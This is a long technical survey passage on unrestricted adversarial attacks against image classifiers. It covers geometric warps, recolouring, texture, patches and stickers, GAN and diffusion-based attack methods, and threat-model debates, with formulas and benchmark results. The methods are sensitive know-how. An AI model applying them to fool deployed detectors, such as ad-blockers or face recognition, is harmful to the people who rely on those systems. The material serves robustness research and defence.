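The full collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select them, classified about 2% correctly, while ordinary networks usually score at least 90% on standard pictures of the same classes. The researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90%. Later models have done far better, but the collection is fixed, and an attacker could repeat the search against a newer model.

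*Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) defines natural adversarial examples with the same formula that Song and colleagues used for unrestricted adversarial examples, but limits the set to images that occur naturally. In the taxonomy by Gilmer and colleagues, the category of such an image depends on whether the attacker chose it. If the attacker searched for the image, it is a non-suspicious input, and it also meets a content constraint if it shows the required object. If the attacker received the image at random and did not change it, it is an indistinguishable perturbation of size zero.

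### The case against the small-perturbation game

Gilmer and colleagues examined the scenarios that papers on small perturbations used as motivation and found that attackers usually had easier options. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A driver avoiding traffic cameras can use a retractable licence plate cover or a clear spray meant to overexpose the photograph. A forger who tricks a cash machine into misreading a cheque gains little, because the bank will reverse the transaction sooner if a teller sees that the cheque image does not match it.

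*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) reports that experience evaluating a deployed system confirmed this criticism. But Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues had published a counterexample within months of the original paper. Their *AdVersarial* (2018) studies ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. An advertising network can inspect the blocker's code, because the code runs on users' computers. The network has to get specific advertisements through and cannot keep trying new ones until one evades the blocker. It also wants users to notice nothing. The researchers fooled all seven visual detectors they tested, with 100% success rates.

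Of these cases, this one is closest to the small-perturbation game, but the match is not exact. Users never see the unaltered advertisement, so the altered one only has to look normal. None of the five action spaces covers this combination of a given starting point and an observer who has no original for comparison.

Other researchers defend the game as a first step. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, agree that Lp limits do not match real threats well, but value them because they are well defined. They argue that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the leaderboard of the same name, likewise describes robustness within Lp limits as necessary but not sufficient.

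The argument holds for the boxing match, because a pirate who may crop the picture may also add faint noise. It is weaker for someone in a disguise, who cannot control individual pixels in the camera's image. Even where robustness to small changes is necessary, it can be a poor predictor of robustness to the attacker's other options. In mid-2018 nobody had broken the handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues under its own rule, which let each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the rule and changed only background pixels, defined as those more than two steps from any pixel brighter than 0.7. The digits stayed legible, but the network's robustness to this attack was 0%.

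In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the history of Lp research as a warning about large language models. Researchers almost always let attackers send these models any text, which makes attacks and defences hard to compare. Robustness to small image changes is a precise problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade, and Rando and colleagues see little hope for vaguer problems if researchers cannot solve precise ones. They recommend well-defined sub-problems for scientific work, but accept looser demonstrations that expose a clear and immediate danger.

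This is closer to Gilmer and colleagues' position than it may seem. Both papers say researchers should state whether they are studying security or the science of how models fail, and Gilmer and colleagues accept the study of small perturbations as part of that science.

### Replacing the observer with a distinguisher

In *SoK*, a systematisation of what attackers know, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) borrow the distinguisher from cryptography to turn the question "Would a person notice?" into a mathematical condition. A distinguisher D is a function that receives an input and is meant to output 1 if it is adversarial and 0 if it is benign. Theirs is "human-like", meaning that its abilities match those of a person or a real detection system. Each action space has its own distinguisher.

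If A is the set of adversarial inputs and B the set of benign ones, the distinguisher's advantage is

ζ = | Pr[D(x) = 1 for x drawn from A] − Pr[D(x) = 1 for x drawn from B] |

Inputs are indistinguishable if ζ = 0, meaning that D flags adversarial and real inputs equally often. If GPT-4o serves as D, the SCOOTER results imply a ζ of at least 0.25 for AdvPP, because GPT-4o flagged 29.5% of AdvPP's images and at most 4.2% of real photographs. For Natural Color Fool, ζ was at least 0.90.

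Fenaux and Kerschbaum consider requiring ζ = 0 too strict in practice, so they add a weaker condition called stealth, under which ζ must shrink at least as fast as log(n)/n, up to a constant factor, as the total number n of inputs grows. No finite experiment can confirm that an attack meets this condition, because a large enough constant will fit any finite set of results. ζ also depends heavily on the choice of distinguisher D, since a distinguisher that never flags anything gives ζ = 0 for every attack.

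They build the distinguisher into a game with a fixed order of play:

1. The defender trains a model.
2. The attacker generates an input and checks it against a distinguisher D′, which represents what the attacker knows about the real one. If D′ flags the input, the attacker tries again.
3. The defender applies the real distinguisher D. If D flags the input, the attack fails.
4. Otherwise the model classifies the input, and the attacker wins if the label is wrong or, in a targeted attack, if it is the chosen one.

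An attack is "grounded" if it begins with a given benign input. The game therefore covers both questions behind the five action spaces, using grounding for the starting point and D for the observer. It also lists what the attacker knows about the model, the data, the training procedure and any added defence, which is more detailed than "white-box" or "black-box".

Fenaux and Kerschbaum narrowed 83 papers to 20 and compared their results for untargeted attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Attackers who knew the training data and procedure could largely make up for having no access to the model. On undefended ImageNet models, one attack with only that knowledge succeeded 93.5% of the time on average, compared with 97.1% for a white-box attack on a single model. The attacks used different norms and budgets, so small differences like this one mean little.

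The survey also corrects for mistakes that models make without an attack. A white-box attack made five defended ImageNet models fail on 68.5% of images on average, but they already failed on 39.3% of unaltered ones. Fenaux and Kerschbaum subtract the square of the second rate from the square of the first, which gives the attack a score of about 0.31. The failure rate on unaltered images is in effect the success rate of the test set attack.

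The framework can describe all five action spaces, but the comparison covers only indistinguishable perturbations, and every attack in it uses an Lp norm to measure changes. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's worked example uses the 0.3 limit on handwritten digits as an indistinguishability test. However, Gilmer and colleagues had listed the paper that set this limit among those whose changes are usually large enough to see. Anyone who applies the formal definition must still find a D that behaves like a person, which is the hard part.

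### What an action space does not tell a defender

An action space describes what an attacker may submit, but not how the attacker makes it. Warping a photograph, recolouring it or redrawing it with a diffusion model can all produce content-preserving perturbations. A defender who knows that attacks will preserve content therefore knows which inputs the model must handle, but not which distortions to train on. One method can also fall into several spaces, since PGD noise may be indistinguishable when small and only content-preserving when larger.

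When Gilmer and colleagues considered how to test defences, they knew of no function that could decide whether a change preserves content. The best measures of image similarity relied on neural networks, which may have the same weaknesses being tested. As a practical substitute, they proposed collecting families of content-preserving transformations, leaving one or more out of training, and testing the model on the ones left out. This also requires sorting attacks by mechanism.

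## Attacks that transform an existing image

A classification by mechanism groups attacks by how the attacker makes the input. Many unrestricted attacks start from an ordinary image and warp it, recolour it or cover part of it. Most of these attacks share one mathematical form, although their results look very different.

### The general form

The attacker chooses a transformation A, which takes an image x and a list of numbers d and returns a new image:

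x′ = A(x, d)

The attacker keeps the transformation A fixed and searches for values of its parameters d that make the model err. For a rotation, d is a single angle. For a warp, d gives the direction and distance to move each pixel. Ordinary pixel noise is the special case A(x, d) = x + d, where x is the original image.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built nineteen attacks on this form for ImageNet-UA, a test of how well models withstand attacks that their developers did not train against. The original version of the paper, by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), introduced four of them, and the full set comes from a 2023 revision. Each attack has a limit ε, and the attacker may submit any image in the set

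S = { A(x, d) : ‖d‖ₚ ≤ ε }

The attacker looks for the member of S with the highest loss. If A is differentiable, the gradient of the loss passes back through A to d, so the attacker can run PGD on d instead of the pixels. The revised paper writes this search as a minimum, although an untargeted attack maximizes the loss. A minimum would suit the original version, whose attacks were targeted and lowered the loss for a chosen wrong label.

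The norm limits d but not how much the pixels change. For example, if A shifts an image sideways by d positions, a limit of |d| ≤ 1 still lets the attacker move a white dot on a black background by one pixel, which changes pixels by the whole brightness range. The limit is still useful because it defines exactly which images the attacker may submit and lets researchers adjust the strength of the attack. But different attacks measure strength in different units, so researchers can't compare a limit on angles with a limit on snowflakes. A limit on d also doesn't guarantee that people can still recognise the picture, so researchers have to justify that separately for each family of attacks.

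### Rotation and translation

The simplest geometric attack has three parameters, an angle φ and two shifts a and b. Engstrom and colleagues move a pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, to

u′ = u cos φ − v sin φ + a
v′ = u sin φ + v cos φ + b

Besides rotations of up to 30 degrees, the attack allowed shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width, or three pixels on CIFAR-10. People easily recognise a slightly tilted object, and limits this small keep most of it in the frame.

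Combining the angles with five shifts in each direction gave 775 versions of every image. Under the worst version of each image, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell to 2.8%, far lower than under rotation alone, and an ImageNet network's fell from 76.0% to 31.4%. A single random version lowered accuracy much less, to 60.9% on CIFAR-10. Shifting an image also cuts part of it off, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell from 91.8% to 6.6% when a black margin was added to keep the whole picture in view.

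PGD works badly on these three parameters. The CIFAR-10 network still classified 62.7% of images correctly after 200 gradient steps, but only 20.1% when the attack tried ten random combinations of rotation and shift on each image and kept the most damaging one. The loss has many local maxima across angles and shifts, and gradient search tends to get stuck at a low one.

Kaufmann and colleagues found the opposite for their own attacks, most of which have far more parameters. A random search with 1,000 tries per image left average accuracy at 74.1%, while gradient search reduced it to 7.2%. Random search can cover three dimensions fairly well, but not thousands.

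### Flow fields

A flow field lets every pixel move separately. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) introduced an attack of this kind called stAdv. Each pixel i of the new image has a flow vector (Δuᵢ, Δvᵢ), which points to the place in the original where the attacker reads its brightness. That place usually lies between pixels, so the attack takes a weighted average of the four pixels around it, a method called bilinear interpolation:

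x′ᵢ = Σ x_q (1 − |uᵢ − u_q|)(1 − |vᵢ − v_q|), summed over the four surrounding pixels q

Here (uᵢ, vᵢ) is the place that the flow vector points to, and (u_q, v_q) is the position of pixel q.

For example, a dark pixel in column 2 has brightness 0.1, and the light pixel to its right has brightness 0.9. The attacker gives the dark pixel the flow vector (0.5, 0), so its new brightness comes from column 2.5 of the same row. Both pixels get the weight (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0) = 0.5. The two pixels in the next row are a full row away, so their weights are zero. The new brightness is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5.

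The movement of half a position changed the pixel by 0.4, or 102 of the 255 brightness steps, whereas the common L-infinity limit allows eight. If both pixels had been equally bright, the same movement would have changed nothing, so a flow field can alter an image only where brightness varies. This fits the flow fields that Xiao and colleagues plotted, where the largest movements were usually near the edges of objects.

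Without some restraint, the attacker could scramble the picture completely. stAdv therefore adds a penalty for neighbouring pixels that move differently:

L_flow = Σ √((Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²), summed over every pixel p and each of its neighbours q

The attacker minimises L_adv + τ · L_flow. L_adv measures how far the target class's score lies below the highest other score. L_flow helps preserve local shapes by penalising differences in movement between neighbouring pixels, and τ, usually 0.05, sets its weight. If one pixel moves by half a position and its four neighbours stay still, the penalty is 4, because each of the four pairs adds 0.5 and the sum counts every pair twice. If the whole image moves together, the penalty is zero, no matter how far it shifts.

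In 2018 the attack made a small CIFAR-10 network give the chosen wrong label 99.6% of the time. The researchers also showed 93 people larger photographs, each paired with its warped copy, for two seconds. Participants picked the warped copy as more realistic in 47% of 2,740 judgements, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They might have noticed more of the warping if they had had longer to look.

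stAdv has a penalty and no fixed limit, so nobody can say in advance which images it may produce. Kang and colleagues adapted it into Elastic, which caps the displacement the attacker chooses for each pixel at ε and then smooths the displacements with a Gaussian filter. ImageNet-UA includes two more geometric attacks. Klotski cuts the image into blocks and slides each one, and Whirlpool twists parts of the image into swirls of adjustable strength.

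### Shifting hue and saturation

The HSV system describes a colour by its hue (its position on the colour wheel, from 0 to 1), its saturation (how vivid it is) and its value (how bright it is). Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, shifted the hue of all pixels by one number and the saturation by another:

H′ = (H + d₁) mod 1
S′ = clip(S + d₂, 0, 1)
V′ = V

Hue wraps around from 1 to 0, and clipping keeps saturation between 0 and 1. Pure red has hue 0 and RGB values (1, 0, 0). Shifting its hue by one third turns it into pure green, (0, 1, 0), so two of its three RGB values change by their full range.

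The picture remains recognisable because brightness shows most of an object's outline, and people name objects by shape more than by colour. This reasoning holds for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which include cars, cats and ships. It is less reliable for ImageNet, where colour helps distinguish classes such as lemons and oranges.

The attacker needs no gradients. Hosseini and Poovendran tried up to 1,000 random pairs of hue and saturation shifts per image, starting with almost no change in saturation and gradually widening the range to find less garish colours first. The accuracy of a 2018-era network on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. The network misclassified more than 14% of the images after the first random hue shift.

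With only two numbers to adjust, the attacker has little control over which mistake the model makes. Targeted attacks succeeded 35.4% of the time on CIFAR-10. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong et al., 2019) reports a 1.2% success rate for the same attack on ImageNet, which has a hundred times as many classes.

### One function for all colours

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, gave the attacker more freedom without letting pixels change independently. Pixel noise adds a separate number to each pixel, while a functional attack applies a single function f to all of them:

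Pixel noise: (x₁, …, xₙ) → (x₁ + δ₁, …, xₙ + δₙ)
Functional attack: (x₁, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Two pixels that had the same colour before the attack have the same colour afterwards. The attacker can turn all the red in a picture light red, for instance, but cannot add random noise to a red car.

In the colour attack ReColorAdv, d describes the function f. The RGB version stores a new colour for each point on a grid of 25 × 25 × 25 colours (46,875 numbers in total) and interpolates for the colours in between. To keep the picture natural, no colour channel may change by more than 0.1, and a smoothness penalty like the one in stAdv discourages the attacker from moving similar colours in different directions, so if greens become lighter, yellow-greens should too.

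The RGB version cut the accuracy of a 2019 CIFAR-10 network from 92.2% to 5.9%. A version in CIELUV, a colour system in which colours the same distance apart look about equally different to people, cut accuracy to 3.0% and produced more realistic colours. Turning the pictures grey before classifying them did not help, because the function can also change brightness.

The first of the two rules makes the RGB version hard to classify as unrestricted. If no channel of any colour changes by more than 0.1, no pixel value does either, so every image the attack produces lies within an L-infinity distance of 0.1 from the original. That is about three times the usual limit, but it is still an Lp limit on the raw input. Laidlaw and Feizi could use the larger limit because an even change of colour is harder to notice than noise of the same size. The CIELUV version has no such limit on RGB values because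 its bounds apply in another colour system.

### Learned recolouring

The attacks above recolour a blue sky and a blue umbrella in the same way. In cAdv, Bhattad and colleagues instead use a neural network, trained to colour black-and-white photographs, to determine which colours are plausible where. The network takes the lightness of each pixel, a few colour hints and a mask that marks where the hints belong, and returns a coloured picture. The attacker optimises the hints and the mask without changing the network.

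To avoid unlikely colours, the attacker first sorts the pixels into eight groups by colour. The network gives a range of possible colours for each pixel, and a wider range means the colour is more ambiguous. A road is nearly always grey, for example, while an umbrella could be almost any colour. The attacker takes 50 hints from the original picture in the four least ambiguous groups. These hints keep the colours in those groups close to the original, so most of the recolouring happens in the other four.

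The researchers also tried changing the colouring network itself, which made the attack easier but the colours absurd. To make a classifier label a photograph of a car as a tench, a kind of fish, the altered network painted the road blue. Colours typical of the target class often appeared in these pictures, which suggests that classifiers associate certain colours with certain classes.

With hints and mask, cAdv made an undefended 2019 network assign the chosen wrong label to 99.8% of ImageNet pictures. The pictures came from only ten classes, chosen to be quite different from one another. Despite the plausible colours, participants in the SCOOTER study rated cAdv's images far below real photographs for realism.

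### Texture

Bhattad and colleagues also built tAdv, which borrows the surface pattern of another photograph. It describes texture with a Gram matrix, a table of how often pairs of visual features occur together. A trained network detects the features, and each entry of the table is

G_ij = Σ f_i(p) f_j(p), summed over all positions p

where f_i(p) is the strength of feature i at position p. The sum discards the positions, so the table records that fur and stripes occur together but not where. tAdv compares features from two neighbouring layers of the network, which gave more natural pictures than using one layer at a time.

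The attacker then changes the pixels to minimise α · L_texture + β · L_class. L_texture measures how far the picture's Gram matrices are from those of the texture source, and L_class measures how far the classifier is from giving the target label. The attack again has the general form A(x, d) = x + d, but with no limit on d. The texture term pushes the changes towards a pattern rather than noise.

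To keep the original object visible, the attacker starts from the original picture, runs only 14 optimisation steps in the standard setting, and takes texture from the target-class picture whose features are closest to the victim's. A random texture source leaves obvious marks, and too much texture makes a photograph look something like a painting. In 2019 the standard version made an undefended ImageNet network assign the target label to 98.0% of pictures. People who saw a tAdv picture beside its original for three seconds chose the altered picture as the real one about 43% of the time.

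The Texture attack in ImageNet-UA draws the edges of objects in black and whitens the rest of the image. The attacker controls how much each pixel fades. This leaves little information for a model that relies on surface patterns.

### Frequency, weather and occlusion

JPEG compression divides a picture into small patches and represents each as a sum of wave patterns, from gradual shading to fine stripes. Each pattern has a coefficient that sets its strength. In the JPEG attack, Kang and colleagues run PGD on these coefficients and convert the result back into pixels. Changing a single coefficient alters a whole patch. JPEG also rounds the coefficients, which would normally block the gradient, so the attack uses a differentiable approximation of JPEG.

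Two other attacks lower the image's apparent quality. Pixel makes parts of it look blocky, and Blur mixes it with a blurred copy in proportions that vary across the image.

The weather attacks simulate snow or fog between the viewer and the scene. The snow attack starts from a mostly empty grid with a few random points, and a filter stretches each point into a flake. The attacker then adjusts the brightness of the flakes. When Kang and colleagues compared optimised snow with random snow, the optimised flakes were fainter but fooled the model more effectively. The fog attack adjusts the random numbers in the diamond-square algorithm, which computer graphics programmers use to draw fog.

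Other attacks cover the picture with patterns that have no natural cause. Gabor adds patches of striped noise, Wood adds rings like those in a plank, and Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons. Polkadot adds circles of adjustable size, and FBM overlays several layers of cloudy noise. Mix blends in a picture from another class. All of these attacks rely on leaving enough of the original visible to be recognisable.

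ImageNet-UA uses eight of its nineteen attacks for its main score. Kaufmann and colleagues picked them for their variety and effectiveness, without first sorting them into families. The table shows the medium setting of each attack. The last three columns give the share of images classified correctly by people, by an ordinary ResNet-50 when d is random, and by the same network when d is optimised. The results date from 2023 or earlier.

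| Attack | What the attacker optimises | Limit on d | People | ResNet-50, random d | ResNet-50, optimised d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic | Displacements in a smoothed flow field | 0.25 (L2) | 92.0% | 62.8% | 4.4% |
| Glitch | Shifts of colour channels within horizontal bars | 0.05 (L-infinity) | 80.2% | 55.8% | 0.4% |
| Pixel | Degree of pixelation in each block | 5 (L2) | 92.6% | 74.1% | 0.3% |
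| JPEG | Coefficients of wave patterns | 3/255 (L-infinity) | 93.4% | 74.3% | 0.0% |
| Snow | Brightness of individual flakes | 15 (L2) | 90.0% | 74.8% | 0.1% |
| Gabor | Points from which striped noise spreads | 0.04 (L-infinity) | 93.4% | 47.7% | 0.9% |
| Wood | Inputs to the waves that draw the rings | 0.05 (L-infinity) | 91.4% | 55.7% | 6.3% |
| Kaleidoscope | Fill colour and border brightness of polygons | 0.1 (L-infinity) | 93.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

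On unaltered images, people scored 95.4% and the network about 76%. These scores are not directly comparable, because people answered multiple-choice questions and could also mark an image as too corrupted to label. People found 16% of Glitch images ambiguous or too corrupted to label, so some of the network's errors under Glitch are on images that people could not read either.

The attacks also differ in how much they depend on optimisation. Snow hardly affected the network when it was random but defeated it almost completely when optimised. Kaleidoscope's random polygons cut accuracy to 6.3%, so that attack would be a serious problem even without an attacker who has access to the model.

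### Patches, eyeglass frames and stickers

A patch attack replaces one part of the image and leaves the rest alone. A mask m has the value 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, and the attacker fills the patch with d:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · d

Each pixel inside the patch can take any value. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels on a 224 by 224 image covers about 5% of it. The attack preserves the image's meaning as long as the patch is small enough, or far enough from the object, for people to see what the picture shows. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks against vision sensors, describes patches as designed to dominate the features that a model attends to, often overriding the original content.

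The mask can have any shape. An attacker can print a glasses-shaped pattern on a frame and wear it in front of a face-recognition camera, or print stickers that cover a few rectangles on a stop sign. Kang and colleagues mention earlier attacks of both kinds but left them out of their test because each requires making a physical object and works on only one type of image. ImageNet-UA includes a similar digital attack called Prison, which lays grey bars across a picture and lets the attacker optimise only the bars. Another attack, Edge, restricts pixel noise to the outlines of objects.

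A physical attacker controls the sticker but not the final pixels. The camera may see it from the side, from far away or in poor light, so one pattern has to work across many views. The attacker can simulate these views and maximise the average loss:

maximise over d the average of L(f(t(A(x, d))), y) over many simulated views t

Faint noise spread over a whole scene is a poor choice for a physical attack because, as Laidlaw and Feizi point out, noise from the surroundings could drown it out. They suggest that large, uniform changes of colour may be easier to carry out.

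### Combinations

An attacker may apply several transformations to one image. Engstrom and colleagues added L-infinity noise to rotated and shifted images and found that the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

Combining two attacks can also produce images that neither can produce alone. Laidlaw and Feizi proved this for grayscale images when one attack scales the brightness of the whole image and the other changes each pixel slightly. For example, an image might have two pixels with brightness (0.5, 0.8). The first attack can multiply both by the same number between 0.9 and 1.1, and the second can change each by up to 0.03. Multiplying by 0.9 gives (0.45, 0.72), and adding 0.03 to the first pixel gives (0.48, 0.72). Pixel noise alone cannot produce this image because the second pixel has changed by 0.08, and scaling alone cannot because the pixels have been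 scaled by different amounts, to 96% and 90% of their original brightness.

Attacks can be combined by applying their transformations one after another and optimising all the parameters together. In one experiment, combining ReColorAdv, stAdv and pixel noise cut an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 5.7%, whereas the strongest of the three alone left it at 26.6%.

The order of the transformations can also affect the result. Adding 0.2 to a pixel of 0.6 and then halving it gives 0.4, but halving it first gives 0.5. Five transformations can be applied in 120 orders, too many to try for each image, so *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) optimises the order too. The method represents the candidate orders with a table of weights and uses gradients to adjust both these weights and the strength of each transformation. Applying only one transformation at each step would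 give little information about the alternatives, so the method computes the loss for the table on a substitute image made without this restriction.

Classifying attacks by mechanism assumes that each attack has only one, so combinations are a problem. An attack that rotates and recolours a picture belongs to both the geometric and the colour family. Listing it under both means counting it twice in totals by family. Listing it under its strongest part makes its family depend on the limits set for each change, since allowing larger rotations could move it from the colour family to the geometric one. A separate class for combinations avoids both problems but groups very different attacks together. Six families allow 57 combinations of two or more, even ignoring order.

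Some attacks with a single name are just as hard to classify. Glitch changes colours by shifting colour channels sideways, which is a geometric operation. Snow can be classed as a weather attack because of how it looks, or as an occlusion attack because it covers parts of the image. cAdv changes colours using a trained network, so it could also be grouped with attacks that use generative models.

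A defender who has only the finished image may also be unable to identify the mechanism, because the mechanism describes the attacker's procedure and different procedures can produce the same image. In the flow-field example, the attacker changed a pixel from 0.1 to 0.5 by moving it half a position, but brightening it by 0.4 would have had the same result.

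## Attacks that use generative models

An attacker can have a generative model produce an image, then adjust that model or its input until the image fools the target model. Most of these attacks use a generative adversarial network or a diffusion model. Rotations and hue shifts, by contrast, follow a formula that the attacker chose in advance.

### From noise to image

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator g takes a list of random numbers z, called the latent code, and returns an image g(z). The discriminator receives both real images and the generator's images, and learns to distinguish them. Training rewards the generator for images that the discriminator classifies as real, so its output comes to resemble the dataset. After training, the generator can produce images without the discriminator, turning each new latent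 code into a new image in a single pass. A class-conditional generator also takes a label y, so if it was trained on digits, g(z, 7) is an image of a seven.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the developer mixes each image x₀ with random noise ε to get xₜ = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε, where a falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise increases. The network learns to predict ε from xₜ. If a is 0.25, a pixel of 0.8 with noise of −0.2 becomes 0.4 − 0.173 = 0.227. A network that predicts the noise correctly can recover the pixel as (0.227 + 0.173) / 0.5 = 0.8. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise, removes part of the noise it predicts, and repeats this many times. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion work on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels. A text prompt usually guides the process.

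### Searching a fixed generator

Song and colleagues use a four-step attack to search for an image that people assign to one class, the source class, but the target classifier f assigns to another.

1. Train a class-conditional GAN on a large set of images. This type of GAN includes an auxiliary classifier c, which learns to name the class of an image.
2. Choose a source class and draw a random starting code z⁰.
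3. Leave the generator as it is and adjust z by gradient descent to lower a loss with three terms.
4. Ask people to label the resulting image.

The loss is L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the second and third terms:

L₀ = −log f(target class | g(z, source class))
L₁ = average over all i of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)
L₂ = −log c(source class | g(z, source class))

L₀ falls as the target classifier becomes more confident in the wrong class. L₁ keeps the code near its starting point. If ε is 0.1, a number in the code that has moved by 0.08 incurs no penalty, while one that has moved by 0.25 incurs a penalty of 0.15. Without this term, every search for a given class might end at the same picture. L₂ penalises images that the auxiliary classifier does not assign to the source class. This classifier replaces a human judge during the search, which works only if it does not make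 the same mistakes as the target. The researchers assumed that it mostly would not, and used human labels to check the results.

The first attacks targeted two certified defences for handwritten digits. One guaranteed that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could succeed on at most 35.0% of digits, and the other guaranteed at most 5.8%. People recognised the intended digit in 86.6% of the generated images that fooled the first classifier and 88.8% of those that fooled the second. The guarantees still hold, because they cover only small changes to existing digits. The attack was much worse at generating the digit 1, which people recognised only 48.3% and 57.3% of the time.

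The second test used targeted attacks on networks with adversarial training.

| Task | PGD success | Latent search success | Latent search plus pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| Photographed digits | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| Faces, classified by gender | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD figures are not directly comparable with the others. PGD could change each image only within a small limit but could aim for any wrong label. For the latent search, the researchers collected images that already fooled the classifier and counted how many kept their intended class, so the rates do not show how often a search fails.

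The images fooled other classifiers less often. The researchers gave the digits that people had accepted to five networks that the attack had not targeted. Accuracy was between 77.1% and 95.1% without pixel noise and between 63.0% and 84.9% with it.

### Tuning the generator to the target

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, retrain the generator instead of searching for a good code. They begin with a finished GAN and continue its training with an extra loss term, which for an untargeted attack is

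l = f(x)_y − max over c ≠ y of f(x)_c

Here f(x)_y is the target classifier's score for the intended class y. If the intended class scores 3.0 and the highest-scoring other class scores 1.2, the term is 1.8. The term is negative when the classifier misclassifies x.

Adding this term to the ordinary GAN loss did not work well, because the changes that made images more adversarial also made them less realistic. When training started from scratch, the gradients of the two terms came to point in almost opposite directions. Starting from a pretrained GAN reduced the conflict. Dunn and colleagues also combined the terms so that the reward for fooling the classifier shrinks once an image fools it. They used this combined loss only in a randomly chosen share of training steps. The other steps used the ordinary loss, which restored some realism. The attacker can trade realism for attack success by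 changing that share.

Dunn and colleagues tested the tuned generator on one of the certified digit classifiers that Song and colleagues had attacked. People assigned 80% of the images that fooled the classifier to the intended class. When asked to find the generated digit among ten images, they missed it about half the time, compared with 90% for random guessing. Once tuned, the generator needs one pass per image. Dunn and colleagues put this at 400 to 2,000 times faster than the latent search, excluding tuning time.

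They also tuned BigGAN, a large image generator, against an ImageNet classifier. Within 40 training steps, more than 99% of its images fooled the classifier. Targeted attacks were harder. They typically took about 100 steps to get more than 10% of images labelled as the target class, and an automatic quality score typically fell from 70 to 12.

The two attacks differed most when the defender trained against them. Dunn and colleagues ran 30 rounds of attack and defence. In each round, they tuned a fresh copy of the original generator against the current classifier, added 80,000 of the generator's images to the training data, and trained the classifier until it labelled almost all of them correctly. After the last round, a newly tuned generator could still fool the classifier with over 80% of its images. The same classifier design quickly learned to resist Song and colleagues' attack. In *Fine-Grained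 Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) also trained a digit classifier on images from the latent search, and its accuracy on such images rose from 12.8% to 84.5%.

This is probably because a fixed generator can produce only a fixed range of images, which a classifier can learn to label, whereas tuning the generator changes that range. But Dunn and colleagues trained their classifier only on images from earlier rounds, so the attacker could always adapt to the latest classifier. They also report no human labels for this experiment, and some of the later images may no longer have shown the intended digit.

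### Editing a photograph through its latent code

An attacker who must start from a given picture can look for a latent code that reproduces it, then change the code. Poursaeed and colleagues do this with StyleGAN, a GAN whose generator takes style inputs and noise inputs at each layer. The style inputs control broad features, and the noise inputs control fine detail. In a generator trained on bedrooms, the style inputs to the top layers set the camera's viewpoint, those to the middle layers determine the furniture, and those to the bottom layers set colours and materials.

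For a real photograph, the attack first finds style and noise inputs whose output matches it as closely as possible. It then moves those inputs in small steps towards a wrong label, usually two to ten steps for an untargeted attack. The attacker can choose which layers to change. Changes to the noise inputs are hard to see, while changes to the style inputs can recolour a scene, shift a pose, or add and remove objects.

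People still recognised the scenes and objects, with majority votes matching the correct label for 99.7% of noise edits and 98.7% of style edits, all made to generated pictures. On ImageNet classes, the edits reduced the accuracy of randomised smoothing, a certified defence, from 63.1% on clean images to 37.8% on noise edits and 21.7% on style edits.

The results on faces are harder to interpret. The classifier distinguished men from women, and some edits removed a man's beard or made a woman's face more masculine. These edits make the face look more like the class the classifier then predicts, so it is less clear that the classifier is wrong. The labelling study did not include faces.

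Attacks that use diffusion models find the code differently, usually by DDIM inversion, which runs the denoising steps backwards from the photograph to the noise that would have produced it. The attacker then optimises this noise and denoises the result. Inversion is only approximate, and a small change to the noise can alter the whole picture. ACA, whose images only vaguely resemble their originals, uses this method.

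Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SCA*, tried to keep the picture closer to the original.

1. A multimodal language model writes a detailed caption of the photograph, which guides the diffusion model throughout.
2. The attack makes a series of noisier and noisier copies of the photograph, each with its own independent noise.
3. For each denoising step, it records the correction that leads exactly from one copy to the next less noisy one. If the model predicts 0.50 for a value that should be 0.56, and the step's noise scale is 0.1, the correction is 0.6, because 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.56.
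4. It keeps the caption and all the corrections fixed, and changes only the starting noise, by at most 0.1 per value, to raise the classifier's loss.

The corrections reproduce the photograph if the starting noise is unchanged. In one example, the attack altered little more than the lettering on a coffee cup and the pattern in the coffee. SCA's images had an average perceptual distance (LPIPS) of 0.14 from their originals, compared with 0.60 for ACA's. SCA took about 10 seconds per image, and ACA took about 125.

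Pan and colleagues also report that SCA fools other models more often than ACA, but their table includes the model that the attack had access to in SCA's averages and excludes it from ACA's. Without that model, SCA succeeds 57.5% of the time and ACA 57.4%, averaged over four sets of attacks, so SCA's advantage is in speed and similarity.

### Diffusion attacks against defences

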